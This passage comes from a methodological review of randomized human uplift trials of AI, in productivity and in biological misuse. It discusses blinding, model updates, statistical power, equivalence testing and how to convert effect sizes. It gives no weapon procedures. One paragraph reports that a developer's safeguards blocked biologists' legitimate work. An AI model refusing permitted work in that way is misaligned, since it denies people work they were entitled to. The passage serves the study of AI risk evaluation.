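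Grading finished work solves that problem but introduces another, in consulting reports and attack plans alike. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy writing without improving the substance. In the answers collected by Zhang and colleagues, those written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear, and the share containing step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher. A grader who mistakes length for quality will overestimate uplift. An experienced grader may also recognize answers from the AI arm by these features, even if the researchers have removed the labels.

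Trials that count successes are less prone to this bias, because how well somebody writes doesn't affect a laboratory measurement. But on a very hard task these trials can miss real help, as the results on intermediate steps in the trial by Hong and colleagues suggest.

### Skill with AI

People with access to a model don't always benefit much from it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants' use of the models over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from AI at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

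A trial with inexperienced users therefore underestimates what practiced users could do. This matters less for an employer, who wants to know what the present staff would gain, including those who prompt badly. It matters more for a misuse trial, because a released model may remain available for years while people get better at using it. A trial can directly measure only how well people use AI now. One interviewee said that safety researchers often confuse this with how well people would use the same model a few years from now.

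Skill also includes knowing how much to trust the model, which varies with the task. In the brand case at Boston Consulting Group, consultants did worse because they accepted GPT-4's wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that novices tended to score higher when they deferred more to the models. This is a correlation, and the more deferential novices may have differed in other ways, but deferring plausibly helped because the models were usually better at biology than the novices were. Training people to distrust AI would probably have improved the consultants' results and harmed the novices'.

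Researchers can recruit people with a certain level of experience, balance experience between the arms, or train everyone before assignment. The last option, which Hong and colleagues used, is the cleanest because any difference between the arms then comes from access alone.

### Models that change during the trial

Paskov and colleagues consider only one of the nine problems to be specific to language models, namely that the model being tested can change without notice. A drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial, but a company can update a chatbot overnight, and the researchers may never find out. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity trial noticed that a public model had begun refusing requests it used to carry out, and the interviewee had no way to get the earlier version back.

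If everyone in the AI arm gets a model update at the same point during the trial, the comparison between arms stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of two models. If people take part at different times, some use the old model and others use the new one. An update that adds refusals makes AI look less capable than it was when the trial began. An update that improves the model makes the estimate too high for the old model and too low for the new one.

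In both large trials with biology novices, the researchers added models partway through. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through their data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the final week, too late to matter much for tasks that took weeks to finish.

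A developer that tests its own model can keep the version fixed, but it may have to test an unfinished one. Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot because the trials take a long time, and it used automated tests to judge that the snapshot was about as capable as the final model. Researchers outside the company need the developer to guarantee access to a fixed version. Results can still go out of date when the version is fixed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and by the time they published it in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

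### Participants who know their arm

Participants know whether they have AI, because a chatbot has no equivalent of the placebo that keeps patients in a drug trial from knowing which treatment they received. Their expectations may affect how hard they try. A person who expected AI and got only a search engine may give up early, which exaggerates the uplift. A competitive person without AI may try harder to make up for the disadvantage, which makes the uplift look smaller.

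Researchers can at least hide which arm each participant was in from the people who grade and analyse the results. Hong and colleagues did so, and participants in both arms reported similar effort, which suggests that disappointment was not a large factor. The problem is harder to limit in METR's trials because developers know whether they used AI and report their own working time.

Paskov and colleagues point out that participants' expectations distort an estimate of what the model itself can do but are a normal part of how people use it. In misuse, expectations may be part of the danger, because if a chatbot gives someone the confidence to attempt an attack they would never have tried alone, the risk rises even if their skill does not. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI expressed more confidence in their answers, and also more frustration. No existing trial can measure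 whether AI makes people more likely to attempt an attack, because the researchers tell participants in both arms to attempt the task.

### What goes unpublished

Productivity researchers can usually publish everything, and METR released the data from both of its trials. Misuse researchers have to withhold some details, and companies that run misuse trials also have commercial reasons to do so. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that it is often unclear from the documents released with new models whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

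Security justifies little of this secrecy, because knowing how many days a trial lasted or how participants were assigned would not help anyone build a weapon. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on human uplift trials, in an appendix. For details that are dangerous, they propose that an independent body examine the full methods and that the company publish that body's statement.

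*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* ranks studies on four levels, according to whether researchers disclose their methods, share their data, have someone verify them, and have others repeat the work. The more outsiders can check, the stronger the claims a study can support. On that scale, METR's productivity trials support stronger claims than Anthropic's misuse trials, even though release decisions depend more on the misuse trials.

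Researchers can run a new model on an old benchmark in hours, but to repeat either kind of human trial they must find new people who have never seen the task. Those people will also have more experience with AI than the first group had, so if the second result is higher, researchers cannot easily tell whether the model or its users improved.

### When the model does as well alone

The fastest-growing problem is that a person may no longer add anything to what the model can do alone. An uplift trial is a good guide to what a model makes possible only if people using the model do at least as well as the model by itself.

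In the invented trial of 40 students, using the chatbot raised the chance of finishing from 25% to 50%, an uplift of 25 percentage points. A student who simply handed the question to the chatbot would have had a 60% chance, a gain of 35 points. Now suppose the next model finishes 90% of the time by itself, but students who use it keep interfering and stay at 50%. The possible gain rises from 35 points to 65, while the measured uplift remains 25.

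The best models working alone matched or beat the people using them in Merali's trial, in Anthropic's protocol trial and on many of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, the control arm in the protocol trial had the lowest average score on the full rubric, 0.27 out of 1, and the model working alone had the highest, 0.68.

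The clearest exception in the study by Zhang and colleagues was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with AI scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Leaked answers may account for some of the novices' advantage.

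Although a trial that includes users' mistakes measures what those people really achieve at the time, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. A model is less dangerous in the hands of users who spoil its good answers, but they can easily stop doing so by leaving an agent to work alone. This takes no practice, unlike learning to collaborate well with a chatbot. Newer products also encourage it, since an agent works through a long task by default unless the user interrupts.

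A language model cannot do physical laboratory work itself, so a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues has no model-only result for comparison. A person remains essential to this work unless it moves to automated laboratories that an agent can instruct directly. The design is therefore failing first for written plans, protocols and code, which most misuse trials have tested.

### What could replace it

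The cheapest fix is to add the model-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed and report the higher of two results, the model's alone or that of the people using it. This keeps the human comparison, and running a model several times costs far less than recruiting another group of people.

A more radical option is to drop the AI-assisted arm and either compare agents with unaided people or test agents alone, as OpenAI's benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks does. Such tests are fast, and anyone can repeat them on each new model. But someone else has already framed the question and gathered the files, which a novice may be unable to do. The tests also can't show what the same person would have found online, or whether a novice would notice a wrong answer, which mattered a great deal on the DNA task in the laboratory trial.

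Many researchers share the worry about losing this kind of evidence. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Most thought research with people was valuable, and several technical researchers criticized their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single score. The main obstacles were time, money and access to participants. The people who agreed to an interview were probably already sympathetic to such research, and much of the discussion concerned harm to users rather than weapons, so the study modestly supports keeping misuse trials in particular.

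Anthropic has largely replaced uplift trials with expert judgment. Experts can assess a model's work on problems that have no answer key, which a trial with a fixed rubric cannot do. But this approach drops the comparison with people who lack the model, so it gives no estimate that another group of experts could check.

For legitimate work, researchers can infer the gain from records of what people produce. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic starts from the eightfold rise in code output and uses the formula M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1). Here M is the rise in code output, g is how much faster coding has become, U is the overall gain in research output, and σ measures how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to M = g, so coding has become eight times as fast. If coding accounts for a third of the value of research work, the overall gain is the cube root of eight,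 or twofold. Kwa argues that other values of σ change the answer little. This method works no matter how much of the code is written by agents on their own, but it replaces the control arm with assumptions about what code is worth. It can't measure misuse, because nobody keeps records of how productive attackers are.

Some interviewees suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could stand in for participants. Researchers could use the agents to find confusing instructions or tasks that are far too hard, cheaply and before any volunteer arrives. But the agents' results would be a bad estimate of uplift, because a model imitating a novice may not make a novice's mistakes.

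Transcripts of real novices, like those Rodriguez and colleagues studied, are a better source of those mistakes. Researchers could put the novices' questions, word for word, to every new model and learn within days whether the advice had improved. They would not learn what a novice would have asked next after a better first answer, or whether that person could have carried out the advice. The questions would also become less typical of novices as people got used to AI, so researchers would still need to run a new trial occasionally to collect new ones.

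## How large an effect could each trial have detected?

The larger productivity trials could reliably detect moderate effects of AI, but most misuse trials could detect only very large ones. When a small misuse trial finds no significant difference, AI may still have helped a great deal. To judge whether AI could have given a dangerous amount of help, a reader needs the trial's confidence interval and a limit for that amount, set in advance.

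### What sample size buys

For a trial that compares average scores in two arms, a short formula gives the smallest true difference that the trial would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two arms, and the result is in standard deviations of the scores. The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the gap between the arms. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on software downloads, shows where the 2.8 comes from. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall below the threshold half the time. For the observed gap to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8.

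OpenAI's trial had 25 experts with GPT-4 and 25 without, so the smallest difference it could detect was 2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.79 standard deviations. Anthropic's protocol trial for Mythos Preview had six people with only the internet and 12 with the model, so the smallest difference it could detect was 2.8 × √(1/6 + 1/12), or 1.4 standard deviations. The last column of the table converts these differences into the share of the control group that an average person with AI would have to outscore, if scores follow a bell curve.

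| Trial | Arms | Smallest detectable difference | Share of control arm outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' shoe tasks | About 125 and 125 people | 0.35 | 64% |
| AI Replication Games | 33 and 35 teams | 0.68 | 75% |
| OpenAI's experts | 25 and 25 people | 0.79 | 79% |
| Anthropic's planning trial | 8 to 10 people each | 1.25 to 1.4 | 89% to 92% |
| Anthropic's protocol trial | 6 and 12 people | 1.4 | 92% |
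| RAND's attack plans | 4 and 8 teams | 1.7 | 96% |

The formula slightly understates the smallest effect a small trial could detect, because a small group also gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI tool for changing habits, used a more exact method for 54 people in two equal arms and got 0.78, where the formula gives 0.76. For arms of 6 and 12, the more exact answer is about 1.5.

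Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people, so OpenAI would have needed 100 experts in each arm to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000. A trial of the median size, 110 people, could detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations if it split them equally between two arms.

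RAND's 12 main teams had 36 people in total, but the formula has to use the number of teams, because each team wrote a single plan. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had a similar problem, with 12 groups of observations. It estimated its power by simulating the experiment many times, because standard power formulas treat every observation as independent and would have greatly overstated it. The simulations showed that some of its comparisons would probably have missed even the largest effects simulated.

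Comparing AI's effect on two kinds of people is harder still. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that this comparison takes about four times the sample needed for the overall effect. Each group contains only half the participants, so the estimate of each group's effect is less certain, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines both uncertainties. Even if experts and students had used the same model, OpenAI's trial could have detected a difference between AI's effects on the two groups only if it was at least 1.1 standard deviations.

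Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With arms of 6 and 12, an observed difference has to exceed about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, every significant result in AI's favor would overstate it at least twofold. Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview helped may well be right, but the measured gap probably indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

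### How 16 developers could be enough

METR's first trial had fewer people than OpenAI's but could detect much smaller effects, because it randomized the 246 tasks rather than the developers. This largely cancelled out differences in the developers' skill. If METR had instead assigned eight developers to use AI and eight to work without it, one or two unusually fast developers could have determined the result, so the smallest detectable difference would have been 1.4 standard deviations.

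METR's adjustment for the developers' forecasts also helped the trial detect smaller effects. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they accounted for roughly 36% of the variation. Removing that variation improved precision about as much as adding 50% more tasks would have.

The confidence interval in METR's trial, from 2% to 39% longer, implies that the trial could reliably detect a slowdown of about 25% or a time saving of about 20%. If AI had saved 24% of developers' time, as they predicted, METR would have found a significant saving more than 90% of the time. The measured slowdown of 19% is smaller than the trial could reliably detect. If it is the true figure, an identical trial would find a significant slowdown only about 60% of the time, so a single repeat that found none would be weak evidence against METR's result.

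But the 246 tasks came from only 16 people, which limits what they can show about developers in general. If a single developer had done all 246, the trial would have measured AI's effect on that developer very precisely and shown almost nothing about anyone else. Randomizing tasks cancels differences in speed between developers, but AI may also help some developers more than others. Suppose its true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even with unlimited tasks, the average for 16 developers would have a standard error of 20 ÷ √16, or five points, as an estimate for developers in general.

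METR's main result analyses the tasks separately, which is enough to learn how AI affected these 16 developers, but generalizing to similar developers requires treating the 16 as a sample. Becker and colleagues tried several methods that do this. Most gave similar intervals, but repeatedly resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. Counting developers instead of tasks also suggests a slowdown, since 12 of the 16 (75%) were slower with AI. If AI were equally likely to speed up or slow down any given developer, at least 12 of 16 would be slower only about 4% of the time.

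Sixteen people are far too few for comparing subgroups. In METR's data, the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor at first appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer said they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Adding that person's tasks moved the estimate for the group to about zero.

Zhang and colleagues gained power in a similar way, by having ten novices answer many questions both with and without AI. Their interval for the odds ratio implies that they could have reliably detected a doubling of the odds of a correct answer.

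### When almost nobody succeeds

In a trial that counts successes, the number of participants can be a misleading guide to how large an effect the trial could detect. When planning the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of novices with only the internet to complete the three core laboratory tasks, compared with 40.4% of those with AI. A one-sided test with about 75 people in each arm would have detected that difference 90% of the time, and they recruited 153 people in total.

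The plan failed mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. Based on expert advice and a pilot, the researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the control arm would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. Only five of the 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 3 would have meant about 17% of novices succeeding with AI.

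When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends almost entirely on the number of successes. In Active Site's trial, four people succeeded with AI, five succeeded without it, and 144 failed. Two more successes with AI would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. To detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate without AI, with 80% power, the trial would have needed at least 250 people in each arm, more than three times as many as it had.

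The same trial had much more power to detect an effect on growing cells, which more than half of the control arm managed. It could reliably detect a rise of about 19 percentage points in the success rate. The observed rise was 13.5 points, so the result was suggestive but not significant. An easier main task, or one scored by how far people got, would have given the trial more power with the same 153 people. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots so that researchers can estimate the control arm's success rate before they choose the sample size.

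When nobody in a small trial succeeds, the true success rate may still be substantial. None of the ten biologists in Anthropic's scenario trial for Mythos Preview wrote a plan that met the company's standard for a notable result. If 26% of such biologists could write one with the model's help, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with a success rate of about one in four. To lower the upper limit on the success rate from 26% to 5%, Anthropic would need about 60 participants, all of whom failed.

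### Does "no significant effect" mean no dangerous effect?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a trial's data are compatible with a dangerous effect. A significance test only checks whether they are compatible with no effect, and data from a small trial may be compatible with both.

An equivalence test addresses the developer's question. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, the smallest effect that would worry them. They conclude that the effect is too small to matter only if the data rule out effects as large as the margin or larger. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, checks for large effects in both directions. For misuse, only the upper limit matters, so researchers can check whether the whole confidence interval is below the margin (a 90% interval corresponds to a 5% test, and a 95% interval is slightly stricter). The table shows four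 invented results for a margin of 0.5 standard deviations.

| Confidence interval | Significant effect? | Dangerous effect ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
| −0.3 to 1.1 | No | No |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes | No |

Readers cannot tell which of the top two rows applies if a report gives only "not significant". Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public results from trials of harmful tasks but found no sample size for four of them, so readers cannot work out from the list what those four trials could have detected. One of the four is Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, which was significant, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, which was not. With only 8 to 10 people in each group, the second result is not evidence that Sonnet 4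 gave little help. The two results also do not show that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4, which would require comparing those two groups directly.

RAND's scores imply that chatbots changed the viability of attack plans by between −1.2 and +0.8 points. Even at the top of that range, the average plan would have scored about 4.3 out of 9, far from satisfactory. This is fair evidence that the chatbots of 2023, with their safeguards on, did not enable the average volunteer team to write a workable plan. The trial can't rule out that they helped moderately, or that they would have helped an unusually able team much more.

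The protocol trial for Mythos Preview had the clearest preset threshold. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, and the 12 people with the model averaged 4.3. Anthropic did not publish a confidence interval, but its other details allow a rough estimate. The best protocol had two critical failures, and at most two participants had fewer than four. Given the average, the standard deviation can't have been more than about 2.5, which puts the bottom of the interval at about 2.7 or higher. A group of 12 was therefore enough to show that biologists like these, with the model, had not yet reached Anthropic's threshold. This conclusion doesn't rely on the control arm of six, but it assumes that 1.8 was the right threshold.

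For the Active Site trial, the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. The trial had low power to detect even a tripling of the odds, but power describes what a trial was likely to find before anyone saw the data. Once the results are in, the interval is the better guide because it also reflects what the trial found. Slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, which made very large benefits implausible.

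Researchers have not agreed on what margin to use. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning trials around a fivefold improvement in performance. The Active Site result rules out an improvement that large, which would have meant a third of the AI arm completing the core tasks. But on a rating scale, a fivefold margin can be meaningless. RAND's internet-only teams averaged 3.52 out of 9, and five times that is 17.6, which is above the maximum score, so every chatbot would pass such a test. Even for success rates, a fivefold margin may be too lenient, because a threefold increase in the number of people capable of a catastrophe would surely matter.

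In a productivity trial at Procter & Gamble, AI's added benefit for pairs was about 0.15 standard deviations and not significant. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4. That range includes the 0.37 that the trial found for people working alone, so the trial does not show that AI is useless to teams.

Showing that an effect is small also takes many participants. If GPT-4 had made no difference to OpenAI's 50 experts, the trial would have had an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.7 standard deviations or more. For the same chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations or more, OpenAI would have needed about 77 experts in each arm.

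### Which mistake costs more?

If a productivity trial wrongly finds a benefit, a firm may pay for a tool that doesn't help, but it can cancel the subscription. Missing a real effect in a misuse trial can be harder to correct, because the developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and can't undo the mistake if attackers have copied the model's weights or learned what they needed. False alarms in misuse trials also do harm, as when Anthropic's safeguards blocked biologists' legitimate work, but that harm is smaller and easier to reverse.

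An invented example shows how this affects the choice of significance level. Suppose developers test 100 models, of which 10 give dangerous uplift and 90 give none. Each trial has enough participants to detect the dangerous effect 80% of the time with a one-sided 5% threshold. The table shows the results of changing the threshold but not the number of participants. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

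| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.36 | 0.45 | 5.8 | 536 |
| 5% | 2.00 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 205 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 18.00 | 18.5 | 68 |

The strictest significance threshold does the least expected harm if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, but the most lenient one does if a miss is 100 times as harmful. No single threshold can suit trials of both research usefulness and biological misuse, and a developer testing for misuse with only a few dozen volunteers has good reason to treat a result as a warning even if it falls well short of significance at the usual 5% level.

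To avoid missing real effects, Vaccaro and colleagues would recruit enough people for 95% power instead of loosening the 5% significance threshold. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests, with both corrected and uncorrected p-values in the report. In OpenAI's trial, a strict correction for all 50 tests would raise the smallest reliably detectable difference among experts from 0.79 to about 1.2 standard deviations.

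*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold for new claims, a p-value below 0.005, because it puts more weight on avoiding false positives. Researchers can choose among many models, prompts, outcomes and analyses, which gives them many chances to find an apparent effect by luck. According to the paper, replications in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. It would allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

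Several results would not pass under this rule. METR's slowdown has a p-value of about 0.03, and the finding that researchers with ChatGPT caught fewer major errors narrowly fails, with a p-value of 0.006. The large gains that Zhang and colleagues and the AI Security Institute found for novices on biology tasks at a computer would pass easily.

The two proposals require almost the same number of participants, but to guard against different mistakes. The table shows how many people each arm needs to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the upper end of the range that the guidelines suggest planning for when the likely effect size is unknown.

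| Significance threshold | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 162 |
| 0.5% | 166 | 248 |

No trial of biological misuse described here had more than 77 people in an arm, so none would meet either standard for an effect of this size.

The proposals conflict less if researchers use different standards of evidence for claiming an effect and for acting on it. The guidelines recommend describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" rather than as significant or not significant, and using equivalence tests for small effects. A developer could follow them by calling a p-value of 0.04 suggestive and still tighten its safeguards because of it. The strict standard would then apply to scientific claims that a model helps, and the developer would have to show that the help stays below a preset margin before relaxing its safeguards.

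## Can the results be put on one scale?

Simple formulas can convert most of these results to a common unit, but equal converted scores don't mean equal help or equal danger. The same score can reflect a large or a negligible change in how many people succeed, depending on how many would have succeeded without AI. A fair comparison would need to test the same people, using the same models, on matched benign and hazard-related tasks, which none of the trials described so far did.

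### Converting the results

The standardized difference is the obvious candidate for a common unit, because researchers can calculate it from test scores, ratings and, with some assumptions, success rates. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, gives a formula for converting an odds ratio in its handbook:

d = ln(OR) × √3 ÷ π

Here d is the standardized difference, OR is the odds ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant √3 ÷ π is about 0.55.

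In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of novices with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The odds of success were 2.21 with AI (68.8 ÷ 31.2) and 1.24 without it (55.3 ÷ 44.7), an odds ratio of about 1.78. The natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.58, and multiplying it by 0.55 converts it to 0.32 standard deviations.

A pass-or-fail task has no scores from which to calculate a standard deviation, so the formula assumes that each person has a hidden score for growing cells and passes if it is high enough. By this measure, AI raised the average hidden score by 0.32 standard deviations. The conversion is correct only if the hidden scores are equally spread out in both arms and follow a logistic distribution, which is symmetrical like the bell curve but has more very high and very low values. Two pass rates are not enough to check either assumption.

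A result about time is harder to convert. In the early Copilot experiment, programmers with the assistant took 55.8% less time, a time ratio of 0.44. Converting that ratio to a standardized difference also requires knowing how much programmers' times varied. The standardized difference would be about 1.7 if times typically differed from the average by a factor of 1.6, but about 0.8 if they differed by a factor of 2.7.

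Becker and colleagues published enough detail about METR's first trial for a rough conversion. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). On a logarithmic scale, the effect is 0.174 and the interval is 0.31 wide. Cochrane's method for getting a standard deviation from a 95% interval first divides the interval's width by 3.92, which gives a standard error of 0.079. With 136 tasks in one arm and 110 in the other, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.62.

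But this is only the variation left after METR adjusted for the developers' forecasts, which accounted for roughly 36% of the total. The full standard deviation is therefore about 0.77, and AI slowed developers by 0.174 ÷ 0.77, or 0.23 standard deviations.

The table shows six results converted in these ways. Positive numbers mean people did better with AI. The interval for the consultants assumes three equal arms of about 126 people each.

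| Task | Original result | Standardized difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices answering biology questions | Odds ratio of 4.16 | 0.79 | 0.53 to 1.06 |
| Novices growing cells | 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% | 0.32 | −0.04 to 0.68 |
| Novices completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% | −0.14 | −0.89 to 0.61 |
| Developers working on their own projects | 19% more time | −0.23 | −0.43 to −0.03 |
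| RAND's teams planning an attack | 0.22 points lower, out of 9 | −0.30 | −1.6 to 1.1 |
| Consultants solving the brand case | 65% correct, against 84% | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.27 |

The effects in such a table can't be compared directly because their units differ. The figure for novices growing cells with AI is about the same as the figure for Procter & Gamble employees working alone with AI to write proposals (0.37). But the unit for the employees is the spread of experts' scores for their proposals, while the unit for the novices is the spread of a hidden score that nobody measured. For METR's developers, the unit is the spread of task lengths, which has little to do with differences between people.

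Cochrane recommends the standardized difference for studies that measure the same outcome in different ways, such as with different depression questionnaires. These six trials measure different outcomes. Their average standardized difference of −0.02 describes none of them well and would change with the choice of trials, so it is not good evidence that AI makes no difference.

### The same odds ratio at different base rates

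The base rate is the share of people who would succeed without AI. Neither an odds ratio nor a standardized difference calculated from one includes it. The table shows what an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to 0.38 standard deviations, means at four base rates.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 45 |
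| 50% | 67% | 1.3 | 167 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.05 | 47 |

Researchers usually give professionals work that most of them can do, while many misuse trials set tasks that most people fail. The same odds ratio would therefore mean many more extra successes among the professionals but a larger proportional increase among participants in the misuse trials.

Base rates also make it hard to apply a result to another group. Suppose only 5% of a less able group would succeed at growing cells without AI. If the cell-growing trial's risk ratio of 1.25 also held for this group, 6.2% would succeed with AI. The figure would be 8.6% if the odds ratio of 1.78 held, and 18.5% if the gain of 13.5 percentage points held. All three measures are correct for the original trial, but the predicted gain for the new group ranges from about 1 to 13.5 percentage points.

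In medical research, according to Cochrane, ratios tend to vary less from study to study than percentage-point differences do, which makes 18.5% the least plausible prediction. Odds ratios and risk ratios are about equally consistent, and Cochrane concludes that no single measure is best for every purpose. Too few AI trials have repeated the same task with different groups to show whether the same pattern holds for AI.

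### When a task has several steps

Making a biological weapon would take many steps, so modest benefits at each one might combine into a large benefit overall. Suppose AI multiplies the chance of success at each of three steps by 1.4. If the steps are independent, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7.

Steps are independent if succeeding at one doesn't change a person's chance of succeeding at the next. In an invented example, AI raises the success rate at each of three steps from 50% to 70%. If the steps are independent, the share of people who complete all three rises from 12.5% to 34.3%, which is the 2.7-fold increase. But if the same people succeed at every step, the share rises only from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold increase, the same as for a single step.

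Results on the three laboratory tasks were far from independent. In the control arm, 55% grew cells, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If the results were independent, about 1.2% would be expected to do all three, or roughly one person out of 76, but five did. Some participants were probably more able or persistent throughout, and the rules also linked two of the tasks by requiring participants to grow cells before attempting the virus.

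Using a statistical model fitted after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on a typical single task and by 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) on the whole core sequence. If the benefits had compounded as they do for independent steps, the second estimate would have been much larger than the first. The trial therefore gives no support for multiplying the single-task estimate by itself to predict the effect on a whole sequence.

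It also does not show that benefits never compound. The model allows for differences in ability between participants, which limits compounding, and very few people completed the sequence. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to use the product of one in the next. To find out how benefits combine, researchers would have to run the whole sequence and have enough people in both arms finish it.

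Harm at one step can also cancel the benefit at others. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at two independent steps but halves it at a third by giving bad advice, the overall ratio is 0.98. An estimate that covers only the steps where AI helps would be too high.

### Five candidate scales

Researchers and companies have described AI's effect in at least five ways that might serve as a common scale. Each keeps some useful information but leaves some out.

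| Scale | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized difference | Direction, and size relative to the spread of scores | How many people succeed |
| Risk ratio | Proportional change in the number who succeed | The base rate and partial progress |
| Time saved | A quantity that employers can put a price on | People who never finish |
| Equivalent expertise | A comparison that is easy to picture | Differences between kinds of expertise |
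| Fold increase against a threshold | A direct link to a decision | Comparability between tasks |

The standardized difference would be more useful if every trial divided by the same standard deviation instead of the one among its own participants. Cochrane suggests sometimes taking the standard deviation from a large outside sample. For AI trials, several hundred people could do a standard task once without AI, and later trials of that task could divide by the standard deviation of those people's scores. This would make trials of the same task comparable, but it would not make a point on a coding test equal to a point on a biology test.

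For misuse, the risk ratio comes closest to measuring how many more people could do something dangerous, but its upper limit depends on how many succeed without AI. In the control arm, 55.3% grew cells successfully, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been only 1.8. Across the three core tasks, only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded, so the limit was about 15. A small risk ratio may therefore mean either that AI helped little or that the task was easy.

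The risk ratio also changes if researchers count failures instead of successes. With AI, the number of people who grew cells was 25% higher, and the number who failed was 30% lower. An odds ratio avoids this problem because counting failures only inverts it, from 1.78 to 1 ÷ 1.78. For ratings, someone first has to choose the score that counts as success, and a different cutoff can give a very different ratio.

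Time saved seems to apply to both laboratory work and programming, but the average time in the trial by Hong and colleagues mixes speed with success. People took an average of about 33 days to grow cells with AI and 39 days without it, a 15% reduction, when everyone who never succeeded was counted as having taken the full 53 days. The median time fell by 31%, from 45 days to 31. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of general efficiency and not as the speed of a particular task.

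Completion time is even less informative when almost nobody finishes. For the whole core sequence, the same kind of average was 51.9 days without AI and 52.0 days with it, out of 53. AI could have brought many people much closer to finishing without changing those numbers. METR's trial didn't have this problem, since its developers could complete most of their tasks with or without AI.

Results could be expressed as equivalent expertise, for example by saying that a novice with AI performs like a graduate student without it. The study by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough version of this because some of its tests had expert scores. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The novices' gain from AI was therefore 132% of the gap between novices and experts. On a test about human pathogens, it was 150%.

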